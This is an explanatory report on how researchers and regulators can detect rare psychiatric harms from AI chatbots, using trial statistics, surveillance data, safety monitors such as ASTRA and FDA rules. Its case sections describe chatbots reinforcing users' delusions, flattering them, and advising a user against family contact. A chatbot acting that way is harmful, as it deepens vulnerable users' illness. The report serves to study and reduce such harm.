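| Self-harm, fatal or not | Outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts, 18 months | 26 per 1,000 | 860 |
| Suicide | The same outpatients, 18 months | 2.4 per 1,000 | 9,700 |
| Suicide attempt | Psychiatric patients in antidepressant trials, about 8 weeks | 1.7 per 1,000 | 13,600 |
| First psychosis | General population, one year | 27 per 100,000 | 87,000 |
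| Suicide | US general population, one year | 14 per 100,000 | 168,000 |

Shorter trials need more people. To detect a doubling of suicides among ordinary Americans within eight weeks, researchers would need more than a million people in each group. People who turn to a chatbot for help are probably at higher risk than the general population and lower risk than the outpatients in the first two rows, but nobody has good figures for them.

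A trial planned around the wrong base rate can be far too small. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* puts the average suicide rate in large collections of antidepressant trials at 862 per 100,000 a year, but warns that converting a few weeks of observation into a yearly rate exaggerates it. The eight suicides in the data from Stone and colleagues give a rate of only about 52 per 100,000 a year, although about a fifth of their participants had no psychiatric condition. If the lower rate were right, a trial planned around the higher one would be about one seventeenth of the size needed.

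### Why the real numbers are larger

These calculations assume that researchers find out what happened to everyone. If 1,000 people get a chatbot, 100 stop responding, and none of the other 900 has a serious crisis, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.33%. But if the 100 stopped responding because they were in serious crisis, the true rate is 10%. Hammad, Davis and Afsar point out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (2024) that uneven dropout can also undo the balance that randomisation created between groups. Researchers can check hospital and death records for everyone, including those who dropped out, but this requires access to private data and misses crises that appear in neither.

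A larger trial does not help if it excludes the people the chatbot harms. If it includes them but they are a small minority, the harm to them barely changes the overall result. If a chatbot doubles a 1-in-1,000 risk for 5% of its users and leaves the rest unaffected, the overall risk rises by only 5%, and detecting that would take about 6.4 million people per group. A trial confined to the vulnerable 5% would need 23,500 per group.

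Researchers should name the few subgroups they are most worried about before they see the results. If they test 20 subgroups of a harmless chatbot's users at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, they have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

A large trial can still miss harms that take time to develop. If 10,000 people use a chatbot for eight weeks, the trial covers about 1,500 years of use in total, but none of it shows what happens to someone after six months. The FDA's drug guideline allows for fairly few long-term patients because most drug reactions first appear within a few months. Nobody has shown that most chatbot harms appear that early, and some of the reported ones took months to develop. The FDA asks for larger or longer studies when related drugs have caused late harms, and the same reasoning should apply to chatbots.

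Updates can make a large body of evidence much less useful. Suppose a company releases five versions of its chatbot, and 2,000 people use each one with no cases of a particular harm. If the versions are equally safe, the company can combine all 10,000 users and put the upper limit on the harm's rate at 0.03%. If the latest version might behave quite differently, only its own 2,000 users count, and the limit is 0.15%. The appropriate limit is probably between the two, but the company needs evidence that the versions are alike before it can claim the lower figure.

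### How pooled trials exposed a risk of antidepressants

Drug researchers have dealt with rare harms by combining trials. In 1991 an FDA advisory committee considered whether the antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) made people suicidal, and found no clear evidence that it did. In 2003, data from several trials of another antidepressant, paroxetine, suggested that it might cause suicidal thoughts and attempts in children and adolescents. The FDA then asked manufacturers to search all their trials in young people for such events.

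The search covered 24 trials with about 4,400 patients, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in about 4% of patients given an antidepressant and 2% of those given a placebo. Stone and colleagues report a pooled risk ratio of 1.95 (95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. Only one trial found a significant increase on its own, and four had no cases.

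The trials had missed it because they were too small. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% takes about 1,140 people per group, and these trials averaged about 180 people in total. In early 2005 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on antidepressant labels.

Stone and colleagues then looked for the same effect in adults. The companies searched their records for fragments of words such as "overdos" and "hang", and removed false matches like "epigastric pain", which came up in the search for "gas". Three raters classified each event without knowing which treatment the patient had received.

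Among adults as a whole, antidepressants did not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour, with odds 0.85 times those on placebo (95% interval 0.71 to 1.02). But this average combined a probable harm to the young with a benefit to the old. Among psychiatric patients under 25, the odds of suicidal behaviour were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo (1.04 to 5.09), while among those aged 65 and over they were much lower on an antidepressant.

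A sample of 99,231 people was too small to determine whether antidepressants affect the risk of death by suicide. Eight participants died by suicide, and the estimated odds ratio was 2.13, with an interval from 0.41 to 10.99. The drugs could have cut the odds by more than half or raised them about elevenfold.

The finding in young people is still disputed. *Risk of Suicidal Behaviors and Antidepressant Exposure Among Children and Adolescents* cites one later meta-analysis that found a 58% increase in suicide-related outcomes, and several others that found no significant increase except with venlafaxine. The pooled trials are fairly good evidence that antidepressants cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour in a small share of young patients during the first weeks of treatment, but they do not show that the drugs increase deaths.

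Warnings can also do harm. *Were FDA's 'Black Box' Warnings on Antidepressants a Mistake?* (Thompson, 2024) describes a review that linked the warnings to more suicide attempts and deaths among young people, possibly because doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants. Suicide trends have many causes, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. But a regulator that acts on a false alarm about a chatbot could similarly drive away people the chatbot was helping.

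Pooling chatbot trials would be harder than pooling antidepressant trials. The FDA had a record of nearly every company trial of antidepressants in the United States, and most of the adult trials had never been published. It has no comparable collection for chatbots, and nobody can search old records for events that researchers never wrote down. A pooled result would also be an average across the chatbots tested, so it could conceal the risk of one dangerous product if the others were safe.

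Simply adding up everyone's results can even reverse the answer, as Hammad and colleagues warn. In this invented example, the chatbot does worse than the comparison group in both trials:

| | Chatbot group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | 12 cases in 200 (6%) | 40 in 800 (5%) |
| Low-risk patients | 12 cases in 800 (1.5%) | 2 in 200 (1%) |
| Both added together | 24 cases in 1,000 (2.4%) | 42 in 1,000 (4.2%) |

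The chatbot looks safer in the last row only because most of its users were at low risk. Researchers avoid this error by comparing the groups within each trial and then combining the differences.

### Counting something more common

Researchers can also study fewer people by counting a precursor, an event that is more common than the harm and tends to come before it. Of the 99,231 adults in the antidepressant trials, 530 had suicidal thoughts or behaviour and eight died by suicide. At those rates, researchers would need about 292,000 people per group to detect a doubling of suicides but only about 4,400 to detect a doubling of suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

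Suicidal thoughts are a useful but far from perfect predictor of suicide. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* describes a study of 84,418 outpatients who completed the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm. According to SPRC's *PHQ-9 and Suicide Prevention*, the 13% who had such thoughts on more than half of days accounted for 53% of suicide attempts and 54% of suicides over the next year. They were seven to eight times as likely as the others to attempt suicide or die by it. But nearly half of the attempts and deaths were among people who had not reported such frequent thoughts.

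A treatment can also change the precursor without changing the harm. In the adult antidepressant trials, the odds ratio was 0.85 for suicidal thoughts and behaviour together but 1.12 for behaviour alone. Both results are compatible with no effect, but someone who saw only the first would have been too reassured about suicidal behaviour.

Chatbots could weaken the link further. A chatbot that encourages people to talk about their feelings might make them more willing to report suicidal thoughts without making them more suicidal. Stone and colleagues considered a similar explanation for antidepressants and doubted it, partly because it would not easily explain why the effect depended on age. A chatbot that always soothes its users could instead lead them to report fewer suicidal thoughts while they put off seeing a doctor. An increase in a precursor is a good reason to investigate, but finding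 no increase is only modest evidence that a chatbot is safe.

### Studying people at high risk

Researchers can also enrol people among whom the harm is common. *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* shows this can work. The trial randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients with frequent suicidal thoughts to usual care or to one of two extra programmes. One offered online training in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, including mindfulness and paced breathing, with reminders and encouragement from a coach.

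Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 patients offered the training harmed themselves or died by suicide, compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care, a difference of about seven cases per 1,000 people. The risk was 1.29 times as high with the training, and the confidence interval (1.02 to 1.64) only just excluded no effect. The increase in severe self-harm was similar in size but not statistically significant, so the evidence suggests harm but is not conclusive. Few people would have predicted any harm from breathing exercises, and therapy chatbots can teach the same skills.

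*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* describes how researchers followed patients through health and death records, which avoided much of the usual dropout problem. This was necessary because only 39% of the people offered the training actively took part. The same increase would have been almost impossible to detect in people at low risk, because at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the study would have needed more than 200,000 people per group.

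Enrolment took three and a half years, and follow-up continued for another 18 months. In that time, a company would probably replace a chatbot's model several times. Patients could still use all their normal mental health services. A chatbot trial with similar patients would need to give them at least the same access, along with staff who could respond quickly to a crisis. As with Therabot, the results would apply only to the combination of the chatbot and those staff.

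### Borrowing from related systems

The rule of three uses only the trial's result. A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior, a range of plausible rates based on what researchers already know, and updates it with the new data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that priors based on real information are especially valuable when nobody has yet seen a case. It also warns that treating a cautious upper limit as the likely rate can lead to bad decisions. For example, a regulator who treated 2.8% as the expected rate of harm after every 106-user trial with no observed harm would reject safe chatbots as well as dangerous ones.

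Researchers who want a prior that is meant to contain no information still have to choose one, because the standard options give different estimates. After no cases in 106 users, one gives an expected rate of about 0.9%, and another gives about 0.5%.

Now suppose that data on similar chatbots suggest an average rate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% probability that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. After 106 users and no cases in the trial, the average falls to about 0.9 in 1,000 and the upper limit to 2.7 in 1,000. That limit is about a tenth of what the rule of three gives, almost entirely because of the data on the other chatbots.

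The estimate is therefore reliable only to the extent that the chatbots are alike. A prior based on Tessa's trial, for example, would have been no guide to the later version with generative AI. Developers who use this method should publish the prior and show how the estimate changes if data from the related systems are given half the weight, or none.

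## How can rare harms be detected once a system is in use?

A harm too rare to show up in a trial can still occur hundreds of times once millions of people use a chatbot. Those cases are hard to distinguish from the much larger number of crises that would have happened without the chatbot.

### News and case reports

Early warnings often come from people who were not looking for a problem. Some ChatGPT users wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to say that the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages, which is how the company's leaders learned of the chatbot's new behaviour, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

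A single report can be enough to show a fault in the reply itself, as it was with Tessa. Suicides and psychotic episodes are harder to interpret because they have many possible causes. In *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for reports of such events in English and French and found 71 articles about 36 cases. Their search went back to November 2022, but all the articles appeared between mid-September 2025 and mid-January 2026, which probably reflects when editors became interested more than when the harm occurred.

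Of the 61 reports with complete information on severity, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric admission. Since there were only 36 cases, these figures must count articles, so a death that ten newspapers covered would count ten times. Just over half of the 61 relied on chat logs or screenshots, and only one cited police or medical documents. Newspapers also have little reason to write about someone who slept badly for a month and recovered. The review shows what kinds of harm to look for, but not how common they are.

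Case reports by clinicians contain more of the patient's history. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 26-year-old American woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs showed that the chatbot had encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy, but she had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the clinicians considered the chatbot one of several factors, not the primary cause.

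Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability draws people into heavy chatbot use, which then makes the illness worse. Coincidence is also likely because so many people use chatbots. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. At the general rate of 27 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, a billion people would have about 5,000 first episodes every week even if chatbots had no effect. Some of those people would have been confiding in ChatGPT as they became ill.

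### Reports to regulators

Regulators have long collected reports of suspected drug reactions. In the United States, clinicians and patients can submit them through the FDA's MedWatch programme, and manufacturers must forward any they receive. The reports go into a national database called FAERS. The FDA keeps a separate database for medical devices, whose makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused.

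The drug database does not record how many people took a drug without any trouble, so analysts compare reports with other reports. If 40 of the 200 reports about one chatbot in a similar database mentioned delusions, the odds would be 40 to 160, or 0.25. If 30 of the 600 reports about all other chatbots mentioned them, the odds would be 30 to 570, or about 0.05. The reporting odds ratio would then be about 4.8, which would be a good reason to investigate the first chatbot. It would not mean that the first chatbot's users were 4.8 times as likely to become deluded.

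A reporting odds ratio can mislead when the people using a product are already at high risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* (Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 962 reports from the first year on the market of esketamine, a nasal spray for depression that other drugs have failed to relieve. The reporting odds ratio for suicide was 5.75 compared with all other drugs. But esketamine's patients were at high risk of suicide to begin with, and when the analysts compared it with another antidepressant, venlafaxine, the excess of reported suicides disappeared, though the excess of reported suicidal thoughts remained. A therapy chatbot would present the same difficulty, because many of its users are already distressed when they first open it.

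Most suspected drug reactions are never reported. Omachonu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies in which the median share of reactions that went unreported was 94%. Publicity also distorts the reports that are made, since people are more likely to report a reaction they have read about. Reports about a chatbot could therefore triple after a well-known lawsuit without any change in the number of people it harmed.

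Consumer chatbots mostly fall outside these systems. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot usually does not present it as a treatment, so it does not have a device maker's duty to report injuries, although some newer laws impose other duties. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes a common category for bad outcomes that follow the use of a chatbot or other digital system, whether or not the system caused them. Reports would classify each event by type, severity, presumed mechanism, user vulnerabilities and system features. They would also need the date and, if possible, the model version, because "ChatGPT" could refer to any of dozens of models.

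### Health records

Psychiatric records include people who never contact a journalist or a regulator. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

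Of 10.7 million notes, 181 notes about 126 patients contained one of these terms. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 of the patients. The largest groups were 11 patients with delusions, six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for instance to learn about their illness or to feel less lonely.

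The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, but this figure is neither a rate of harm nor a lower limit on one, because some or all of them might have become just as ill without a chatbot. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers say the notes are not evidence of cause.

The search must also have missed most chatbot use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50% of people had used chatbots for their mental health. If even a quarter of the Danish patients had done so, that would be about 13,500 people, and the search found a mention of chatbots for fewer than one in 100 of them. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered other populations and the Danish records begin before ChatGPT's launch. But staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only "Replika".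 *The Parallel Consultation* adds that patients who admit to using a chatbot may not disclose what they told it.

Notes mentioning chatbots became more common during the study. Aarhus University's *New research* describes the cases as only a small part of the total. That may be right, but the increase could also come from wider chatbot use or from clinicians starting to ask about it.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents that includes an AI-generated entry on the study. The entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, treats the study as evidence of harm that has already occurred and states that chatbot use "directly led to" worsening conditions and suicides. Incident counts from the database will therefore include an entry based on a causal claim that the researchers declined to make.

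### Company logs

The companies have records of nearly everything their users type. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show signs of suicidal planning, which is the basis for the figure of more than a million users a week. The same share may be unusually attached to the chatbot, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, though the groups overlap. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that 0.07% of some 800 million weekly users would be 560,000 people.

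OpenAI cautioned that these estimates might change materially as its methods improved. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that keeps short notes about earlier signs of danger, so that ChatGPT can recognise a risk that spans several conversations. The publication contains no new estimates of how many users show such signs. Multiplying the 2025 shares by the number of users in late 2026 would be guesswork, because both the users and the model have changed.

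A conversation log can show that a user is in crisis without showing whether the chatbot caused it. A woman who tells ChatGPT that she has chosen a date to die may have chosen it before she opened the app. Her message would look the same in the log whether the chatbot then pushed her closer to suicide, talked her out of it or made no difference. Users can also be harmed without writing anything that a detector would flag, as when a man skips his sister's wedding on a chatbot's advice. And when a user stops writing, the company can't tell whether he has died, recovered or switched to a competitor.

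Logs are much better suited to measuring what the chatbot does than what happens to users. OpenAI estimated that an update led to 65% fewer replies that fell short of its standards in challenging mental health conversations. The company did not report whether users fared better.

### Why most alarms about a rare state are false

Detecting these signs is also difficult in itself. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is in a dangerous state. A detector flags 90% of the people who are in that state (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of those who are not (its specificity). Among 100,000 users, it would produce these results:

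| | In the dangerous state | Not in that state |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the detector | 90 | 999 |

The proportion of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 999} \approx 8\%$$

The detector rarely flags a healthy person by mistake, but there are so many healthy people that false alarms outnumber correct detections by 11 to one. For half of its alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to be about 99.9%.

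False alarms also make it hard to estimate how common the state is. The detector flags 1.1% of users, which is 11 times the true share. A company can correct for this only if it knows the error rates very precisely. If it believes that the specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%, the corrected estimate will be about 2.1 per 1,000, more than double the true rate. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can greatly change the numbers it reports.

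If 8% of a detector's alarms are correct, whether it is good enough depends on what follows an alarm. Showing a helpline number to 11 people who don't need it in order to reach one who does seems reasonable in most conversations, but sending the police to 11 wrong addresses does not. Having staff read each flagged conversation first would help, but a 1% false alarm rate among 800 million people would give them about eight million false alarms to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already has to review.

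### Monitors from outside the company

A monitor could check conversations independently of the chatbot's own safeguards. *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes one called ASTRA, developed at Rush University Medical Center in Chicago. ASTRA instructs the language model GPT-5 to check a whole conversation for eight kinds of risk, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's.

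To test ASTRA, three licensed clinicians wrote 100 artificial therapy conversations. They were told to make about half of the risks subtle, such as a user who calls life pointless. Two people then judged which risks each conversation contained, and a third settled their disagreements. These are ASTRA's results for five of the categories, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Risk | Sensitivity | Specificity |
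|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 100% (84 to 100) | 100% (95 to 100) |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 94% (71 to 100) | 98% (92 to 100) |
| Chatbot mishandles thoughts of self-harm | 74% (54 to 90) | 100% (95 to 100) |
| Chatbot mishandles thoughts of harming others | 93% (68 to 100) | 99% (94 to 100) |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% (46 to 85) | 99% (93 to 100) |

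The perfect score in the first row doesn't show that ASTRA would raise few false alarms in use. About a fifth of the test conversations involved thoughts of self-harm, so only about 80 could have produced a false alarm. The result is compatible with a true specificity of 95%. If one real user in 1,000 had such thoughts, only about 2% of the alarms from a monitor with that specificity would be correct.

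ASTRA also missed about a quarter of the conversations in which the chatbot responded badly to thoughts of self-harm, the ones a safety monitor most needs to catch. Szoke and colleagues state that the findings do not show that ASTRA is ready for use with real people. They suggest that future versions might deliberately err towards false alarms, as smoke detectors do, if somebody has the resources to respond. A monitor and a chatbot that run on the same underlying model may also misjudge the same conversations.

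Outsiders can also test a company's alerts by holding conversations that should trigger them. This shows how often the alerts fail, which is hard to learn from real users because nobody knows which of them were in danger. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported a test of the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alert arrived.

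OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the dispute. They said that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced an alert. Even a sample of a dozen accounts is informative. If working alerts caught half of such conversations independently, they would miss 12 in a row only about once in 4,000 attempts. The result therefore depends mainly on whether the alerts were active.

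### Deciding when there are too many cases

A company or regulator that can count harms, such as emergency admissions for psychosis, still has to decide when the count is too high. It will want to check often so that it can act early. But if it ran an ordinary significance test on each month's admissions, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, a harmless chatbot would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

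Sequential testing solves this by setting a threshold that allows for repeated checks. Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed the standard version in the 1940s. Suppose that, from base rates, the company expects $\mu$ admissions among its users up to a certain date, and it worries that the chatbot may be doubling the risk. If $X$ admissions have occurred, and they occur independently, the data are

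$$2^X e^{-\mu}$$

times as likely if the risk has doubled as they are if the chatbot has no effect. Each admission doubles this ratio, and it shrinks steadily as time passes without one.

The company chooses the error rates it can accept, for example a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling of the risk. Under Wald's test, it raises the alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches 0.80/0.05, or 16. It stops and concludes that the risk has not doubled when the ratio falls to 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. It keeps counting while the ratio is between those limits.

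| Admissions expected so far | Stop, no doubling | Keep counting | Raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
| 5 | 4 or fewer | 5 to 11 | 12 or more |
| 10 | 12 or fewer | 13 to 18 | 19 or more |
| 20 | 26 or fewer | 27 to 32 | 33 or more |

When the company expects ten admissions, it therefore raises the alarm at 19. A researcher who checked only once, at that point, would call 16 statistically significant. The company's threshold is three higher because it checks continuously, which may let it learn of a serious problem after seven admissions instead of waiting for a fixed date.

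The test is reliable only if the expected number of admissions is accurate. People who confide in chatbots may be at higher risk than the population from which the company took its base rate. If their risk is 1.5 times as high for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to around 40%. The test can also miss a real increase if the company hears of only some of the admissions. An alarm should therefore lead to an investigation, and perhaps a pause in signing up new users, before anyone concludes that the chatbot is to blame.

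### Using people as their own comparison

Researchers can avoid guessing at a base rate by comparing periods in the same person's life. They would find people admitted for psychosis, divide each person's year into weeks with and without heavy chatbot use, and see which kind of week the admissions fell in.

Suppose that 60 people were admitted and that each of them used a chatbot heavily in about 20% of the weeks. If heavy use made no difference, about 12 of the 60 admissions should fall in those weeks. If 24 do, the rate in weeks of heavy use is

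$$\frac{24/0.2}{36/0.8} = \frac{120}{45} \approx 2.7$$

times the rate in other weeks. Because each person is compared only with themselves, differences between people that stay the same all year, such as genes, childhood or a long-standing diagnosis, cannot produce this result. The method also needs data only on people who had the event, which makes it practical for rare harms.

It does not account for things that change from week to week. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep three hours a night and spend the rest of the night talking to the chatbot. The illness would then cause both the heavy use and the admission, and the chatbot would seem to have caused the admission even if it had no effect. Researchers can partly check for this by looking at the weeks just before heavy use began. If symptoms or doctor visits were already increasing, the illness probably came first.

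Comparing the weeks when people use a chatbot with the weeks when they don't can assign slow harms to the wrong period. If a man develops a delusion over three months of intense conversations, then stops using the chatbot and is admitted to hospital two weeks later, his admission is counted in the period without use. Researchers can extend the exposed period to cover some weeks after use stops, but they have to choose how many in advance, and nobody yet knows the right number. The method is best suited to harms that appear quickly, such as a manic episode after several nights of chatting.

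### Releasing a new version to some users first

Random assignment can separate the chatbot's effect from the user's illness more reliably than either of these methods. Software companies often release an update in stages, and they can choose at random which users get it first.

Suppose a company gives a new version to 100,000 randomly chosen users and leaves another 900,000 on the old one. If one user in 10,000 has a psychiatric emergency each month, there should be about ten cases in the first group and 90 in the second. Chance alone would produce 20 or more cases in the first group less than 1% of the time, so if that many occurred, the company could withdraw the new version before the other 900,000 people received it. The users on the old version provide the base rate, so the company would not need one from an outside source.

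Each user has to stay on the assigned version, and the analysis must include those who quit. The new version might change how openly people talk, so flagged messages would be a poor outcome to compare. The company would need follow-up surveys or health records instead.

A staged release shows only whether the new version is more or less safe than the old one. If both versions double the risk of psychosis, the comparison will show no difference. Researchers could learn more when a health service or university first offers a chatbot, by randomly assigning some people to get access immediately and others a few months later. This works less well for ChatGPT because most people on the waiting list could already use it.

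Some people will reasonably object that this means experimenting on vulnerable users without their knowledge. The objection is strongest when the company already suspects that the new version is dangerous, and in that case it should not release that version at all. But giving an untested update to everyone at once exposes more people to the same uncertainty, and the company learns less from it. The company could address much of the concern by telling users that versions may differ, having an independent committee monitor the results, and agreeing beforehand when to stop.

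### Linking conversations to health records

All of these methods depend on connecting what happened in a conversation with what happened to the person. At present, the company has the first kind of information and the health service has the second. Morrin proposes joining them in three steps. Clinicians would file a brief report whenever they suspected that a chatbot had contributed to an episode, and would invite the patient to donate the transcripts. Researchers would then, ideally, link the transcripts to health records of admissions, medication changes, self-harm and detention under mental health law.

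Østergaard's research agenda begins with case reports, written with the patient's consent, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. These reports would be easy to start collecting, and clinicians could add details that logs lack, such as how much the patient was sleeping or whether they had stopped taking their medication.

Morrin expects the system to replace anecdotes with denominators and effect sizes. Clinician reports alone cannot do that, because they cover only people who became ill. If 80% of the donated transcripts contained flattery, flattery might be dangerous, or chatbots might flatter 80% of all users. Researchers would also need transcripts from users who stayed well, preferably people who had signed up before anything went wrong.

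Letting researchers read transcripts to detect rare harms raises serious privacy objections. A transcript may contain things that a person has never told anyone, and removing the name does not make it anonymous if it describes an unusual job, a small town and a brother's overdose. The brother has not consented to researchers reading about him. A user having a psychotic episode may be unable to give valid consent, and one who has died by suicide cannot give it. Users might also speak less freely if they thought researchers would read their words, so monitoring meant to protect them could discourage them from asking for help.

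Morrin proposes using as little data as possible, storing identities separately from conversations, and letting approved researchers work only inside a secure computer system. Clinicians could wait until a patient has recovered before asking for consent, and let the patient delete passages or withdraw later. These safeguards don't remove the risk entirely. The sample will also be skewed, because people who agree to donate will differ from those who refuse, and those with the most disturbing conversations may be the least willing to share them.

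For the Danish study, the regional authority waived the need for consent, so the researchers could search every patient's notes instead of relying on volunteers. But privacy rules prevented them from describing the 38 cases in any detail or giving exact numbers for groups smaller than five. Other researchers therefore cannot check whether they would have judged the same cases harmful.

Researchers can answer many questions without reading conversations. To compare weeks of heavy and light use, or an old version with a new one, they need only the dates, the time spent and the model version. The company and the health service could each replace names using the same secret code and send their data to an independent centre. The centre would match the two sets and give researchers a table without names or messages. Researchers could then ask for consent to read transcripts only where the table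 showed an unexplained excess of harm.

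## What evidence do laws and regulators require today?

How much of this evidence a US company must collect depends mainly on whether the chatbot's intended purpose makes it a medical device. Software is not a device if it is for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and is unrelated to disease, according to the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026). Under the FDA's policy, for example, a company that says its product helps people manage stress is making a wellness claim, but one that says it helps treat an anxiety disorder is selling a device, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026).

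A company can avoid running a trial by promising less. If its advertising says "everyday stress" instead of "anxiety disorder," it may be able to launch the same chatbot without submitting anything to the FDA.

FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) explains that a product's design and distribution, as well as its advertising, can show its intended use. The FDA could therefore treat a "wellness" chatbot as a device if it takes users through a course of treatment for panic disorder. The agency does not enforce its device requirements for some devices it considers low-risk, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day" when they feel more anxious.

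Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI told the FDA's advisers in November 2025 that wellness products like Ash could remain low-risk under the existing policy. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, argued at the same hearing that the categories overlap, because a vulnerable user can quickly go from a mild problem to a crisis. Zuckerman's view fits the evidence better, because many people who ask AI for help are already severely distressed.

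### Three routes to market

A company whose chatbot is a medical device usually needs FDA authorisation before selling it. The authorisation route depends on how risky the device is and whether a similar one is already on the market.

| Route | Devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Low to moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the existing one |
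| De Novo | Low to moderate risk, with no similar device | The device is safe and effective, given controls that the FDA sets for its type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective in its own right |

A generative therapy chatbot has no close equivalent on the market, so the first one would probably have to use De Novo or premarket approval. If it were authorised through De Novo, competitors could apply through 510(k) by comparing their chatbots with it. That would be a weak basis for clearing them, because a trial of one chatbot provides little evidence of how often another does harm. The FDA could address this by requiring a trial of each product. It already requires well-controlled trials for the computerised behavioural therapies it regulates, which do not use AI and which patients use alongside their usual care.

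For psychiatric software, the FDA typically expects a randomised trial because many people in such trials improve on a placebo. The comparison group should ideally get a sham, a product that looks the same and takes as much time but lacks the therapeutic element. For a therapy chatbot, the sham might be a chatbot that talks about films.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a diabetes app in which patients talk to a language model, according to the law firm Steptoe. The patient's doctor sets the treatment plan and a fixed algorithm calculates insulin adjustments, while the language model only handles the conversation. Reviewers can therefore check the risky part, the insulin adjustments, separately from the conversation. In a therapy chatbot the conversation is the treatment, so reviewers could not separate the two.

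### What the FDA's advisers wanted

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, how to judge a therapy chatbot built on a language model. In the hypothetical case the committee considered, a doctor prescribes the chatbot to an adult with major depression who keeps refusing therapy but is willing to try software. The patient uses it alone at home.

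FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that committee members wanted trials to measure how well patients cope with daily life and how often the chatbot misses a safety event, as well as any fall in PHQ-9 scores. Members also advised that trials exclude as few people as possible and begin with clinicians supervising. The published trials of Therabot and Kai fall short of this advice because they excluded many of the people at greatest risk.

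The committee also thought that waiting lists might not be ideal comparison groups. This is sensible when testing whether a chatbot works, since people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing. But a waiting list can reveal harms that a sham would hide. If chatting for two hours every night makes people lose sleep, users of a sham like the film chatbot will lose sleep too, and the trial will show no difference. A trial with both kinds of comparison group would be more informative than a trial with only one.

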